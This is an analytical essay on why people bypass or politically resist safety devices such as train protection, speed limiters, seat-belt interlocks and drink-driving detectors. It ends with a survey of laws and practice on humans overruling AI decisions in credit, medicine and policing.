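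A crew may take over a locomotive that somebody else has altered. The FRA reads the word "knowingly" in the law as covering a crew who carelessly failed to notice the alteration, but it chose to pursue only people who actually knew. It will infer knowledge from the circumstances, for example when the damage is in plain sight.

The tape at Chase was behind a closed cover. Under this policy, a crew who tested the whistle, heard nothing and left anyway would be liable for tampering. A crew who skipped the test might not be, although they would have broken the rule that requires it. Drafters who adopt the same standard therefore need a separate penalty for skipping the test, at least as heavy as the one for knowingly running with a disabled device, so that people can't reduce their liability by not checking.

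### The open valve at Wootton Bassett

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive Tangmere, built in 1947, was hauling a 13-coach charter train from Bristol towards Southend. The locomotive had both of Britain's ordinary protection systems: AWS, which gives a warning the driver can cancel, and TPWS, which brakes the train automatically at selected places. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs what happened.

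As the train approached the junction, it passed a magnet that set off a warning horn for a temporary speed restriction. The driver had 2.7 seconds to cancel the horn but took 4.1, so the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and call the signaller. Instead he signalled to the fireman, who opened a valve that isolated the system and released the brakes after the train had slowed by only 8 mph.

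During those 12 seconds the horn had sounded again, this time for a caution signal. The driver cancelled it within half a second and never saw the signal, perhaps because he was busy with the brakes. The next signal was red. The train went over a TPWS speed trap at 53 mph where the limit was 45. This triggered the automatic brakes, but the open valve stopped them from working. The driver saw the red signal too late and stopped 550 metres beyond it, across the junction. A passenger train had cleared the junction 44 seconds before he passed the red signal.

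The investigators calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have overrun by about 420 metres but would have stopped clear of the passenger train's route. Neither man fully understood that the valve disabled TPWS, their last protection, as well as the warning they considered a nuisance. Tangmere's displays still looked normal with both off. Designers can prevent this mistake by giving each function its own isolating switch, or by making the cab display show plainly that every protection is off.

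The crew wanted to avoid a delay, because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again and would probably have held up the trains behind. Brake applications were fairly common on Tangmere because drivers missed the horn, which produced 90 to 95 decibels in a cab where the background noise could reach 91. That day the driver also had his head out of the side window because steam was obscuring the windscreen. Crews had complained, and in 2013 the maintainer moved the horn closer to the driver, but this seems not to have helped.

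The operator, West Coast Railways, did little to control use of the valve. The valve was supposed to carry a seal, but nobody recorded the seals' numbers, and most crew members said they had never seen one. Estimates of how often crews used the valve to release the brakes ranged from nearly every journey to two or three times in several years. The company had stopped sending an inspector on each steam train, and it checked data from the train's recorder only after an incident.

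Network Rail, which owns the track, barred the company from the main line for several weeks that spring, but in October 2015 another of its firemen bypassed a TPWS brake application near Doncaster to save time. A court later fined the company £200,000 and gave the Wootton Bassett driver a suspended prison sentence. By July 2017 the rail regulator considered at least three of the investigators' five recommendations implemented (Stewart, 2017).

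### Lorries and cars

EU law generally allows a driver nine hours at the wheel in a day, so a lorry with its limiter raised from 90 to 100 km/h could cover up to 90 km more, though it would burn more fuel. The operator gets most of the gain, and a driver seldom has the software to change the setting. Penalties therefore need to reach the operator and the workshop as well as the driver.

Altering a speed limiter is easier to detect than borrowing a car to avoid an interlock. A lorry that police radar clocks at 110 km/h on a level road almost certainly has a limiter that is missing, faulty or set too high. Small alterations are harder to detect. Gene Michaud's limiter was set only 4.4 km/h above Ontario's maximum, and an officer has to read the engine's computer to be sure of a difference that small. Falsifying the speed signal usually also makes the tachograph, which records driving time and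 distance, show too few kilometres. An inspector can check the recorded distance against toll records.

Evidence from other lorry equipment suggests that tampering is not rare when it saves money. In late 2017 British roadside examiners searched 3,735 lorries and found 293, about one in 13, with a device to cheat the emissions controls or with controls that did not work. Some of the 293 may simply have had broken controls, and examiners may have picked lorries that looked suspicious. The figure also can't be used to estimate tampering with speed limiters, because police radar can detect speeding but not emissions cheating.

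Switching off intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is lawful, unlike tampering, but it has the same effect on safety. In the Which? survey, 46% of drivers switched it off at least some of the time, but the share of trips without ISA must be lower. If those drivers switched it off on half their trips, ISA would be off on 23% of all trips.

Drivers' reasons for turning ISA off are less clear than the motoring press suggests. In *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don't trust them* (Doyle, 2026), Thatcham's chief executive says that a system that misreads limits frustrates drivers "and they turn it off". But Thatcham measured the misreadings, not whether drivers turned the system off, and most of those who turned ISA off in the Which? survey gave a different reason. University of Sheffield researchers found that many British drivers they interviewed liked the idea of ISA but knew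 little about it. *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (Road Safety Knowledge Centre, 2025) reports that a leaflet and a short animation made people more willing to use it, and that the effect lasted a month. These materials changed what people intended to do, which is easier than changing what they do on a daily commute.

Better evidence would require cars to record how much of each journey the driver spends with ISA off. Researchers have measured the use of other driver aids by checking the settings of cars brought in for servicing, but that would not work for ISA, because it comes back on at every start and an inspector would always find it on.

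### Annoyance or weak enforcement

People who design safety devices tend to blame tampering on annoyance, while people who police them tend to blame weak enforcement. If annoyance is the cause, people should bypass irritating devices more often than unobtrusive ones when enforcement is equal. If weak enforcement is the cause, they should bypass the same device more often where nobody checks.

In the mid-2010s, IIHS researchers checked nearly 1,000 cars at dealers' workshops, and their findings support the first claim. Drivers had left the systems that warn of or prevent a frontal crash switched on in 93% of the cars, but lane-keeping systems in only 51%. Drivers faced no penalty for switching off either. Lane-keeping systems intervene much more often, frequently when the driver is in no danger. Annoyance may not explain the whole gap, because drivers may also value protection from a frontal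 crash more.

Washington's income figures support the same conclusion. Rich and poor offenders face the same law, but the poorest, for whom the cost is the greatest burden, are the least likely to install interlocks.

Some evidence also supports enforcement. The Wootton Bassett driver had correctly answered questions on the rule in his last test, yet he broke it in front of three other people. The investigators thought he would have been unlikely to do so with an inspector in the cab. They also found no specific reports of similar habits at other companies that run steam trains, where a forced stop causes as much delay, though they did not search those companies' data. But most other steam locomotives had louder horns, so their crews also had less reason to tamper.

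I think the burden a device imposes gives people a motive to tamper with it, and a lack of checking lets one person's shortcut become everybody's routine. Whether to reduce the burden or improve checking first depends on whether the burden is a defect. A horn that drivers cannot hear, or a camera that reads 80 as 50, burdens drivers and helps nobody, and a law that punishes them for escaping it punishes them for the manufacturer's mistake. But a drink-driver's annoyance at a car that won't start after four beers comes from the device working as intended, so no redesign will remove it and only checking will help.

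Regulators can tell which problem they have by looking for an unusual number of interventions. If one locomotive brakes itself far more often than others on the same route, it probably has a faulty horn, and its crews will soon find a way round the automatic braking. Regulators could require operators to count automatic brake applications for each vehicle and explain the outliers. On Tangmere this would have taken little effort. Although recordings survived from only three days before the incident, and the channel that should have monitored the valve had not worked for almost a year, investigators found that crews had bypassed the brakes on two of the three days.

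## Choosing whom to bind and keeping their consent

People who resent a safeguard can vote against it as well as tamper with it. In 1974 the US Congress abolished the requirement for a device that had roughly doubled seat-belt use in new cars, because so many owners hated it. Since the 1990s, European lorry drivers have had speed limiters they cannot override, and they have protested far less. A mandate's survival seems to depend partly on whether it binds everyone who buys a new car, people convicted of an offence, or workers and companies in a licensed trade.

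### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear a seat belt, and no state required them to. NHTSA wanted airbags or something else that would protect people without their cooperation. Car manufacturers objected to the cost, and Ford executives took their case to President Nixon in 1971. NHTSA then agreed to accept an interlock instead. From August 1973, nearly all new cars would start only after the people in the front seats had buckled up. The system also checked that they buckled up after sitting down, so an owner could not defeat it by leaving the belt fastened behind his back.

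Leon Robertson of IIHS found that 59% of drivers wore belts in these cars, against 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. NHTSA estimates that a lap and shoulder belt cuts a driver's risk of death by about 45%, so that increase should reduce drivers' deaths by about 16%. The true reduction was probably smaller, since the drivers most likely to crash tend to be the least likely to buckle up.

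Robertson's figure also means that about four in ten drivers had found a way round the device within months. Some had good reason to complain. The passenger seat had a weight sensor, so a bag of shopping or a dog on the seat could keep the car from starting, and a failed switch could strand a driver who always wore a belt. But many owners disliked the interlock even when it worked, because it stopped them from doing something legal that mainly endangered themselves.

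The House of Representatives voted against the seat-belt interlock by about seven to one in August 1974, and President Ford signed the repeal that October, little more than a year after the first cars with the device went on sale. The same law barred NHTSA from requiring a belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. A buzzer can't strand a driver, so Congress cannot have been reacting only to malfunctions, and it would probably have repealed a more reliable interlock too.

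Ten years later the states began to require people to wear seat belts, starting with New York in 1984. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's law in a 1986 referendum, but most of the laws survived. Belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to around 90% today, partly because of campaigns and changing habits. Americans put up with a legal duty to buckle up far more readily than with a car that enforced it, perhaps because a driver who breaks the law risks a fine but still gets to work.

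Congress relaxed the ban in 2012 and removed the eight-second limit. NHTSA may now accept a belt interlock as one way of meeting a safety standard, but it still may not require one. At the start of 2025 NHTSA issued a rule requiring a front-seat warning that continues until the occupant buckles up.

### The campaign against the "kill switch"

Section 24220, the US law that calls for drink-driving detectors in new cars, has not yet led to any being installed. Opponents call the requirement a "kill switch" and have already forced four House votes on it.

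| Date | Who voted | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Full House | Cut off funding | 201 | 229 |
| January 2026 | Full House | Cut off funding | 164 | 268 |
| May 2026 | Transportation committee | Delete the section | 27 | 37 |
| June 2026 | Appropriations committee | Cut off funding | 33 | 26 |

The Federalist's *House Republicans Help Dems Preserve ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2023) reports that Democrats cast 210 of the 229 votes against the first proposal to defund the mandate, which leaves 19 from Republicans. The House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) records the second vote, in which 57 Republicans opposed defunding, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House*. Opponents of the mandate therefore lost ground in the House between 2023 and 2026, although the phrase "kill switch" had spread widely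 in the meantime.

They won for the first time in June. Two Republicans and a Democrat sponsored the successful amendment, according to *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* (Moran, 2026). The head of MADD said it turned a requirement into "the possibility of a study". *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27. The Senate and the full House, which had rejected a similar proposal by 104 votes less than five months earlier, would still have to agree. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026) reports that NHTSA had still not formally proposed a rule in late October.

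The May and June votes are not good evidence of whether NHTSA's report that the technology was not ready led to the win in June. The agency sent the report to Congress after the January vote and before the June one, but the transportation committee also voted after the report, in May, and kept the section. The two committees have different members, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Live Coverage of the T&I Mark-up of BUILD America 250* notes that section 24220 belongs to a third committee, which may have discouraged some members from voting to remove it in May.

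The statutory section describes in-car equipment that detects impairment and gives nobody outside the car a role. The campaign's most repeated claim, that the law empowers the government to disable cars remotely, is therefore wrong. The Ron Paul Institute's *US House of Representatives Refuses to Kill the Automobile ‘Kill Switch’ Mandate* (2026) makes this claim. Hughes's *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (2026) and Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* both rebutted such claims in July.

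Opponents have better arguments. Representative Michael Cloud, one of the sponsors in June, objects that the system treats every law-abiding driver as a suspect. Nearly every driver it tested would be sober. A convicted driver's interlock tests somebody already found guilty, and American police usually need a reason to suspect a particular driver before they demand a breath test, but Section 24220 requires no such reason.

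Section 24220 also does not address what happens to the readings. A sensor that judges sobriety could produce a record that an insurer, a prosecutor or a spouse's divorce lawyer would want. Drivers have reason to worry, because in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on drivers' location and behaviour without proper consent. Congress could forbid cars to store or transmit individual readings. Cars could still block drunk drivers just as well, but regulators would need an anonymous count of blocks to find out how often the sensors are wrong.

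The third problem is that drivers have no remedy. A sober person whose car won't start has nobody to appeal to, and someone slightly over the limit may be right to drive away from a wildfire or a violent partner. Section 24220 does not mention an override. Fix also quotes NHTSA's warning that stopping a car in a traffic lane could have "significant unintended consequences".

MADD replies that drunk drivers kill 32 Americans a day and that the technology could save more than 10,000 lives a year. The people killed include passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the risk. The public case for a drink-driving detector is therefore stronger than the case for the 1974 interlock, which mostly protected the person it inconvenienced, even if the detector annoys as many people.

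### Warnings for everyone

Europe's intelligent speed assistance (ISA) also comes with every new car, but it met little opposition. In April 2019 the European Parliament approved the regulation that contains it by 578 votes to 30. Drivers who dislike ISA can switch it off, so they have less reason to campaign for its repeal.

Great Britain had left the EU by the time the rule took effect and did not adopt it, though Northern Ireland has to apply it under the post-Brexit arrangements. Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* reported in 2024 that manufacturers were fitting ISA to British cars anyway, because they build for the much larger EU market. British motorists therefore got the device without Parliament requiring it.

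Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, expected many drivers to tire of switching ISA off and learn to live with it. He also called it "a sign of things to come", with cars increasingly deciding what their drivers may do. Jack Cousens of the AA, a motoring organisation, reassured drivers that it was only advisory. Both men may be right. Some drivers resist a warning because they expect a limiter to follow, and the reports in 2026 of a European limiter without an override are unlikely to have eased their concern.

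In California, a speed warning proved much easier to pass than a speed block. In January 2024 state senator Scott Wiener proposed that new cars should be physically unable to exceed the limit by more than 10 mph. He later reduced this to a brief sound and light when the driver exceeded that margin, starting with 2030 models, and the legislature approved it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that the federal government already sets vehicle safety standards and that a separate Californian rule would create a patchwork. He did not object to the warning itself, so the veto is little evidence of whether Californian drivers would have tolerated it.

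### Limiters for convicted speeders

American states have been much quicker to bind people who have already broken the law. Governing's *Vehicle Speed-Limiting Technology Gets a Foothold in State Law* ties the 2025 push for speed limiters to a driver who had nearly 100 traffic violations in two years and killed a mother and two of her daughters in Brooklyn. Washington, D.C., passed a law in 2024 allowing speed limiters for dangerous drivers. Virginia followed in March 2025, when a Republican governor signed a Democrat's bill, according to Autobody News' *Virginia Becomes First State to Require Speed Limiters for Reckless Drivers*.

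Virginia's programme began on 1 July 2026, and WTOP News' *New Virginia law lets judges put the brakes on extreme speeders* (2026) describes it as the first that any state has fully implemented. Accounts differ on how much choice judges have. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Will Require Speed Limiting Devices on Reckless Drivers’ Cars* (2025) says that courts must order a speed limiter for anyone convicted of reckless driving at more than 100 mph, while Carscoops' *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?* says only that judges can. Insurance Journal adds that the licensing department must offer the limiter to some repeat offenders as an alternative to losing their licence or going to jail.

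The device finds the car's position by satellite, looks up the speed limit and prevents the car from accelerating past it. It can't brake or switch off the engine. About 100 drivers had one by early November, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, cited in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026). Offenders must fit one to every car they have permission to drive. This stops them from simply using another car, the easiest way round an alcohol interlock, but only if the authorities know about that car. Tampering can lead to jail, and one driver is already in trouble for it.

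The override lets the driver exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is started. Each use gains about 67 metres on a car travelling at the limit, just about enough to overtake it once. It also helps a little when merging.

The override does almost nothing when the device places a car on the wrong road, as some drivers report it has. If a car on a 65 mph highway seems to be on the 35 mph street beside it, the override allows only 40 mph. The accelerator would presumably not respond until the car had coasted down to that speed, and a car that loses 0.5 metres per second every second drops 10 mph in about nine seconds, with traffic behind. Designers could reduce the danger by keeping the previous limit for a while when the new one is implausible, since a car can't get from a highway to a side street without leaving by a ramp. The rule could also allow a longer override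 that the driver must explain afterwards. Fortune reports that the device can alert the authorities whenever a driver presses the override button, so most of the technology for this exists.

Despite these faults, offenders who can choose between the limiter and a licence that only lets them commute tend to choose the limiter, according to Hurd. The police say the same in Interia Motoryzacja's *GPS pomylił drogę i auto nie chciało przyspieszyć. Nowa kara dla piratów* ("GPS got the road wrong and the car would not accelerate"). Offenders consent under pressure, but the choice still matters because someone who picked the device over something worse has less reason to fight it, and because the state learns how burdensome people find it.

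It will take much longer to find out whether the programme saves lives. At the national rate, a hundred drivers who each cover 12,000 miles a year would together be involved in about one fatal crash every 67 years. If they were ten times as dangerous as the average driver, they would be involved in about one every seven years. Washington, D.C., launched its programme in 2025 and had published no results by July 2026, according to Carscoops. States could publish how fast each offender's car travelled before and after the order if they made offenders carry a recorder for a few weeks before switching the limiter on.

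Other states are following before there is any evidence. Washington State has passed a law that takes effect in 2029. In Illinois, two offences in a year will trigger the requirement (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). Maryland's governor signed a pilot into law in June (Harman, 2026, *Maryland law aims to slow super speeders with help from technology*). Hurd also lists Georgia and New Mexico, a separate scheme in New York City, and ten more states where legislators introduced bills in 2026.

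Amy Cohen, who founded the campaign group Families for Safe Streets, says in Daily Press' *Tougher speeding law is in development* (2026) that safety laws usually take three or four legislative sessions but that this one has passed in a single session "in every state so far". Her count seems to leave out states where a bill is still pending, but a dozen states taking up an idea within two years is still fast.

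### How far guilt goes

Offender laws are popular partly because they bind few people, and for the same reason they can't prevent many deaths. The Daily Press article describes the case behind a bill being drafted in Michigan, in which a teenager drove at 105 mph in a 25 mph zone and killed his passenger, Flynn Mackrell. A limiter would have prevented that speed, but an offender law would have required one only if the driver already had a bad enough record. Similarly, most drunk drivers in fatal crashes have no earlier drink-driving offence.

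Legislators can widen the group by lowering the threshold, but then guilt becomes less clear. The Michigan bill would count camera violations as well as ordinary speeding tickets. A camera usually photographs the number plate, so the owner gets the penalty whoever was driving, and a parent could end up with a limiter because a son sped. That may be reasonable if the aim is to make a dangerous car safer, but it's harder to defend as a punishment. Such a rule should let owners show that somebody else was driving.

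*Lawmakers gut major DUI reform through 'hostile amendments'* (Hepler and Lewis, 2026) reports that a California Senate committee gutted a drink-driving bill in August 2026, against the sponsor's wishes and despite the bill's broad support. The committee removed the requirement that first-time offenders install an interlock, according to KFI AM 640's *Lawmakers Gut Major DUI Reform Bill* (2026). Including first offenders roughly triples the number of people who must install one, and they are more likely to be voters' relatives and colleagues than to be habitual drunks. One committee's vote can't show which of these considerations mattered, but it does show that a conviction isn't always enough to get a mandate passed.

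### American truckers defeat a limiter

Legislators can more easily justify binding people who drive for a living. Truckers already hold a special licence, pass medical checks and obey limits on their hours. In 2016 NHTSA and the federal truck safety regulator proposed requiring speed limiters on new vehicles above about 11.8 tonnes, and asked for comments on limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year. The government withdrew the proposal in July 2025, saying that the available data did not justify it.

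The main trade association for large carriers had supported the idea of a limiter, while the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents small truckers, fought it. One of the small truckers' best arguments was that many western states let trucks travel at 75 mph or more, so a 65 mph limiter would have stopped drivers from doing what state law allowed. The number of cars that pass a truck each hour also rises in proportion to the difference in speed, so if cars travel at 75 mph and trucks slow from 70 to 65, twice as many cars have to pass each truck.

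The two sides also had different financial interests. Many large fleets already limit their trucks to save fuel, so a mandate would have cost them little and slowed their smaller competitors. American drivers may drive 11 hours a day, and many are paid by the mile. Driving 5 miles an hour slower for a full day means 55 fewer miles, or $33 less pay at 60 cents a mile. The independents therefore had reason to suspect that the large carriers' interest in safety was partly commercial, though that motive does not make limiters any less safe.

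European lorry drivers accepted a similar device because it barely restricts them, capping their speed at or above their legal limit on most motorways. Ontario's limiter also lets truckers drive slightly above the limit, and it survived Gene Michaud's court challenge.

The independent truckers had less success against the electronic logging device, which records driving hours automatically and became compulsory for most long-distance truckers in December 2017. They lost in court and in Congress. Drivers complained that the devices were expensive and intrusive, but the devices enforced existing legal limits on driving hours, so it was hard to argue against them without defending false paper logs.

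### Railroads win time

American railroads delayed the requirement for positive train control (PTC) by five years but never got rid of it. The 2008 law set a deadline of the end of 2015, which few railroads were close to meeting. They had to invent much of the technology and make each company's equipment work on the others' tracks, and a federal review of the sites for thousands of radio masts held up construction for about a year.

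In September 2015 several large railroads warned Congress that running trains on the affected lines after the deadline would be illegal, so they would stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals such as chlorine, which water companies need to disinfect drinking water. Within two months Congress responded by moving the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowing extensions of up to two more years. *Major Railroad Safety Technology Installed By Deadline* (Omaha Daily Record) reports that by December 2020 the system covered all of the nearly 58,000 miles of track that needed it.

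Bob Chipkevich, who had run railroad investigations at the NTSB, said that the work could have been finished years earlier. After the original deadline passed, at least five people died on passenger trains in crashes that PTC should have prevented, three near DuPont, Washington, in December 2017 and two in South Carolina the following February. Stopping the trains in January 2016 might have been worse, since many passengers would have driven instead. The penalty Congress had set was too severe to use. Smaller fines that grew with each missed stage, such as building towers or fitting locomotives, would have put pressure on the railroads from the start without threatening water supplies.

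The companies that had to pay for PTC resisted it, but the train drivers' unions had long supported it, even though it overrules their members. A driver who misses a signal can be killed or lose his licence, and PTC protects him from both. Among independent truckers, the same person often bought the truck, drove it and lost income because of the speed limiter. To judge whether a mandate will meet resistance, drafters should find out who pays and who drives, and consult the two groups separately.

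### An exemption for electric vans

Companies can also ask to be exempted from a mandate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a REGULATION OF THE EUROPEAN PARLIAMENT AND OF THE COUNCIL* (2025) and its companion directive would exempt electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes from the 90 km/h limiter. The Commission argues that the vans' extra weight comes from batteries and that small businesses avoid them partly because of the cost of the limiter and the tachograph. Governments could also exempt the vans from the tachograph on domestic trips.

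In *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), ETSC opposes both exemptions. It says that mass and exposure to risk should decide which vehicles carry a limiter, whatever powers them, and that crashes involving light goods vehicles killed 2,630 people in the EU in 2018. A 4.25-tonne van at 130 km/h has about twice the kinetic energy of the same van at 90, but only 21% more than a 3.5-tonne diesel van at 130, which is legal now. ETSC's argument from mass therefore also supports limiting the diesel vans, as it has urged elsewhere. If legislators won't do that, exempting the electric ones removes a real inconsistency but reduces safety somewhat.

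The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, took a middle view. It voted 205 to 1, with 3 abstentions, to ask that any exemption be conditional and that the Commission evaluate it after a certain time (*Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements*, 2026). That is sensible, provided somebody starts recording the vans' crashes before the limiters are removed.

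Once legislators set a boundary, companies have a reason to seek a wider one. The same package would create a class of small electric cars up to 4.2 metres long, and the Commission intends to exempt them from new safety requirements for ten years. ETSC understands that manufacturers want the limit raised to 4.35 metres, which would include some urban SUVs. A limit based on weight or length is easy to check, but manufacturers can design cars to fall just inside it.

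### Why some mandates last

The table sets out the main cases. Its fourth column records whether the law already forbade what the device prevents.

| Mandate | Who had to accept it | What the device does | Already illegal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, US | Buyers of new cars | Blocks | No | Repealed within about a year |
| Drink-driving detector, US | Buyers of new cars | Would block or limit | Yes | Still law, but no rule |
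| Speed assistance, EU | Buyers of new cars | Warns or resists | Yes | In force |
| Court-ordered limiters, US | Convicted speeders | Blocks, with a small margin | Yes | Spreading |
| Lorry limiters, EU | Operators and drivers | Blocks | Mostly | In force since 1994 |
| Truck limiters, US | Operators and drivers | Would have blocked | Not in many states | Withdrawn |
| Positive train control, US | Railroads and crews | Blocks | Yes | In force, five years late |

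A mandate is easier to keep when it binds people who have broken the law, as the speeder laws show, but guilt doesn't explain every case in the table. European motorists and train drivers had done nothing wrong, and their mandates survived. Holding a professional licence doesn't explain the pattern either, because American truckers defeated one device and had to accept another. The number of people affected matters less than it first seems, since ISA comes with every new car in the EU and drew only 30 votes against it. The number probably matters more for a device that blocks, because each additional innocent person might one day be unable to start the car.

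The effect of errors on consent is harder to judge. Virginia's limiters sometimes misidentify the road, and nobody seems to be campaigning to abolish them, perhaps because a hundred convicted speeders get little sympathy. Almost every intervention against drivers who have done nothing wrong is an error, so the same fault rate would cause far more anger in ordinary cars. Accuracy therefore matters most politically in mandates that bind everyone, where the base-rate problem also makes it hardest to achieve. But accuracy would not have saved the 1974 interlock, because its correct interventions were also unpopular.

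The fourth column fits the outcomes best. The two mandates that failed outright would have stopped people from doing something legal. Most of the others enforced a rule that people already had to obey, so opponents were left to argue about cost, privacy and reliability. The drink-driving detector would also enforce an existing law, and its mandate is still law but has not taken effect.

Seven cases are too few to prove this pattern. It may partly reflect differences between European and American politics, since two of the three successes that bind people without requiring a conviction are European. PTC and the logging device show that Americans don't reject every machine that overrules or watches them, but both bind people at work.

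If the pattern holds, a drafter who wants a machine to enforce something new should first make it a legal duty and wait until most people accept it. American states did this with seat belts, and NHTSA could require a persistent front-seat warning only after most drivers wore them. People die during the wait, and in 1974 waiting would have been hard to defend to anyone who had seen Robertson's figures. But the interlock lasted only a year, and belt use in new cars then fell again.

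## What law, practice and experiment say about overruling AI

Train crews, lorry drivers and convicted drink-drivers have to yield to machines that measure a speed or a breath sample. But when AI makes judgements about people, such as whether to release a defendant or whether a mammogram shows cancer, legislators have mostly protected the human decision-maker's power to overrule it. Malpractice law and some employers discourage overruling, and experiments have found mixed results on how well people use that power.

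### Laws that protect the human decision

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes furthest. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants, scores people's credit or helps police estimate who will offend. The manufacturer must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or reverse any output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

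Neither article applies yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The listed uses were due to come under the rules in August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July, postponed the start. One reason was that the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would show manufacturers how to comply. By October they had published one standard, on quality management.

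Article 14 of the EU AI Act resembles the rule that every new European car must have an off switch for its speed assistance. The article guarantees that a person can overrule the machine but does not require anyone to do so. It also does little to stop an employer from formally giving staff that authority and then penalising them for using it.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under official guidance, a decision is still solely automated if a human just rubber-stamps it, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

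In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a score can be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. So the more reliably people defer to a score, the more likely European law is to treat it as an automated decision. A statute that obliged officials to follow an algorithm would fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts such decisions, but it could probably use the exception for decisions authorised by law if it protected the rights of the people affected.

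American states have concentrated on health insurance. Since January 2025 California has barred insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and a licensed clinician has to make that decision. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed similar laws that year. California's ban does not stop software from approving claims. It requires a human decision where an error does more harm, since a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval costs the insurer money. Wisconsin's Supreme Court set a limit for judges in 2016, allowing them to consider a risk score when sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence.

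Anthropic and OpenAI also promise human control, in published rules that require their models to accept correction and shutdown by the people legitimately in charge of them. But an organisation can control a machine without letting its staff overrule it. A railway can switch off its train protection although its drivers can't, and a hospital could likewise keep full control of an AI and still order its doctors to follow it.

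### Malpractice law

An American patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is the skill and judgement of a reasonably competent doctor in the same position. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), argue that this standard will require doctors to use AI once it is demonstrably better at diagnosis. In states that judge doctors by ordinary negligence rules, refusing a better and affordable tool would be unreasonable. In states where following professional custom is still a defence, the duty would arise later, once most of a specialty used AI. MRI scanners followed this path. Early ones cost about $3 million to buy and install, but failing to order a scan is now often malpractice.

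Froomkin and colleagues think that using a diagnostic machine leads doctors to obey it. A doctor who overrules a machine with a much better record takes a "terrible malpractice risk", while one who follows it meets the professional standard even if the machine is wrong, unless any competent doctor would have seen that the diagnosis was absurd. They worry that if doctors stopped overruling the machine, the records used to train later systems would come mostly from the machine's own decisions, and a consistent error could go unnoticed. They would change the standard of care to require a doctor's meaningful participation, though they admit that paying for both the doctor and the machine would be expensive.

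Mock jurors' reactions seem consistent with this argument. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, about 73% sided with the patient when a radiologist had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with about 56% when no AI was involved. The difference was smaller when the researchers told jurors how often the AI raised false alarms.

Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law better average accuracy is not enough to oblige doctors to follow AI, partly because a tool can be better overall but worse for patients who are rare in its training data. A duty to follow it would arise only if regulators had approved the tool, a body such as NICE (which issues treatment guidance for the English health service) had endorsed it, the patient fell within its intended use, and the doctor could find out in clinical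 terms why it gave its answer. Once those conditions are met, Berz would expect a doctor who departs from the tool to give a clinical reason, not just unease, which is already a mild duty to obey.

The condition about reasons is the weakest. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. Explanations may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers concluded that such transparency is necessary but not sufficient. The endorsement condition is stronger, since it requires somebody to check the tool on the relevant patients before any doctor is held accountable for ignoring it.

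Average accuracy also does not settle whether people should be barred from overriding a machine. That depends on whether the person or the machine is right more often when they disagree.

### Rules and employers that discourage overrides

Some public bodies already come close to requiring staff to obey a machine. Spanish police use a scoring system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. Officers may raise the risk level but not lower it. An outside audit in 2022 found that they left it unchanged about 95% of the time. VioGén is a statistical formula rather than modern AI, but the rule would work the same way with either. Because the rule only lets officers increase the woman's protection, its main danger is that they accept a score that is too low.

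Kentucky tried a softer version in 2011, when a law made release without cash bail the default for defendants whom a risk score rated low or moderate and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson found that judges overruled the default more than two thirds of the time, and that the small rise in releases wore off as they returned to their old habits. Having to give a reason changed little, probably because nobody with power over the judges acted on the reasons.

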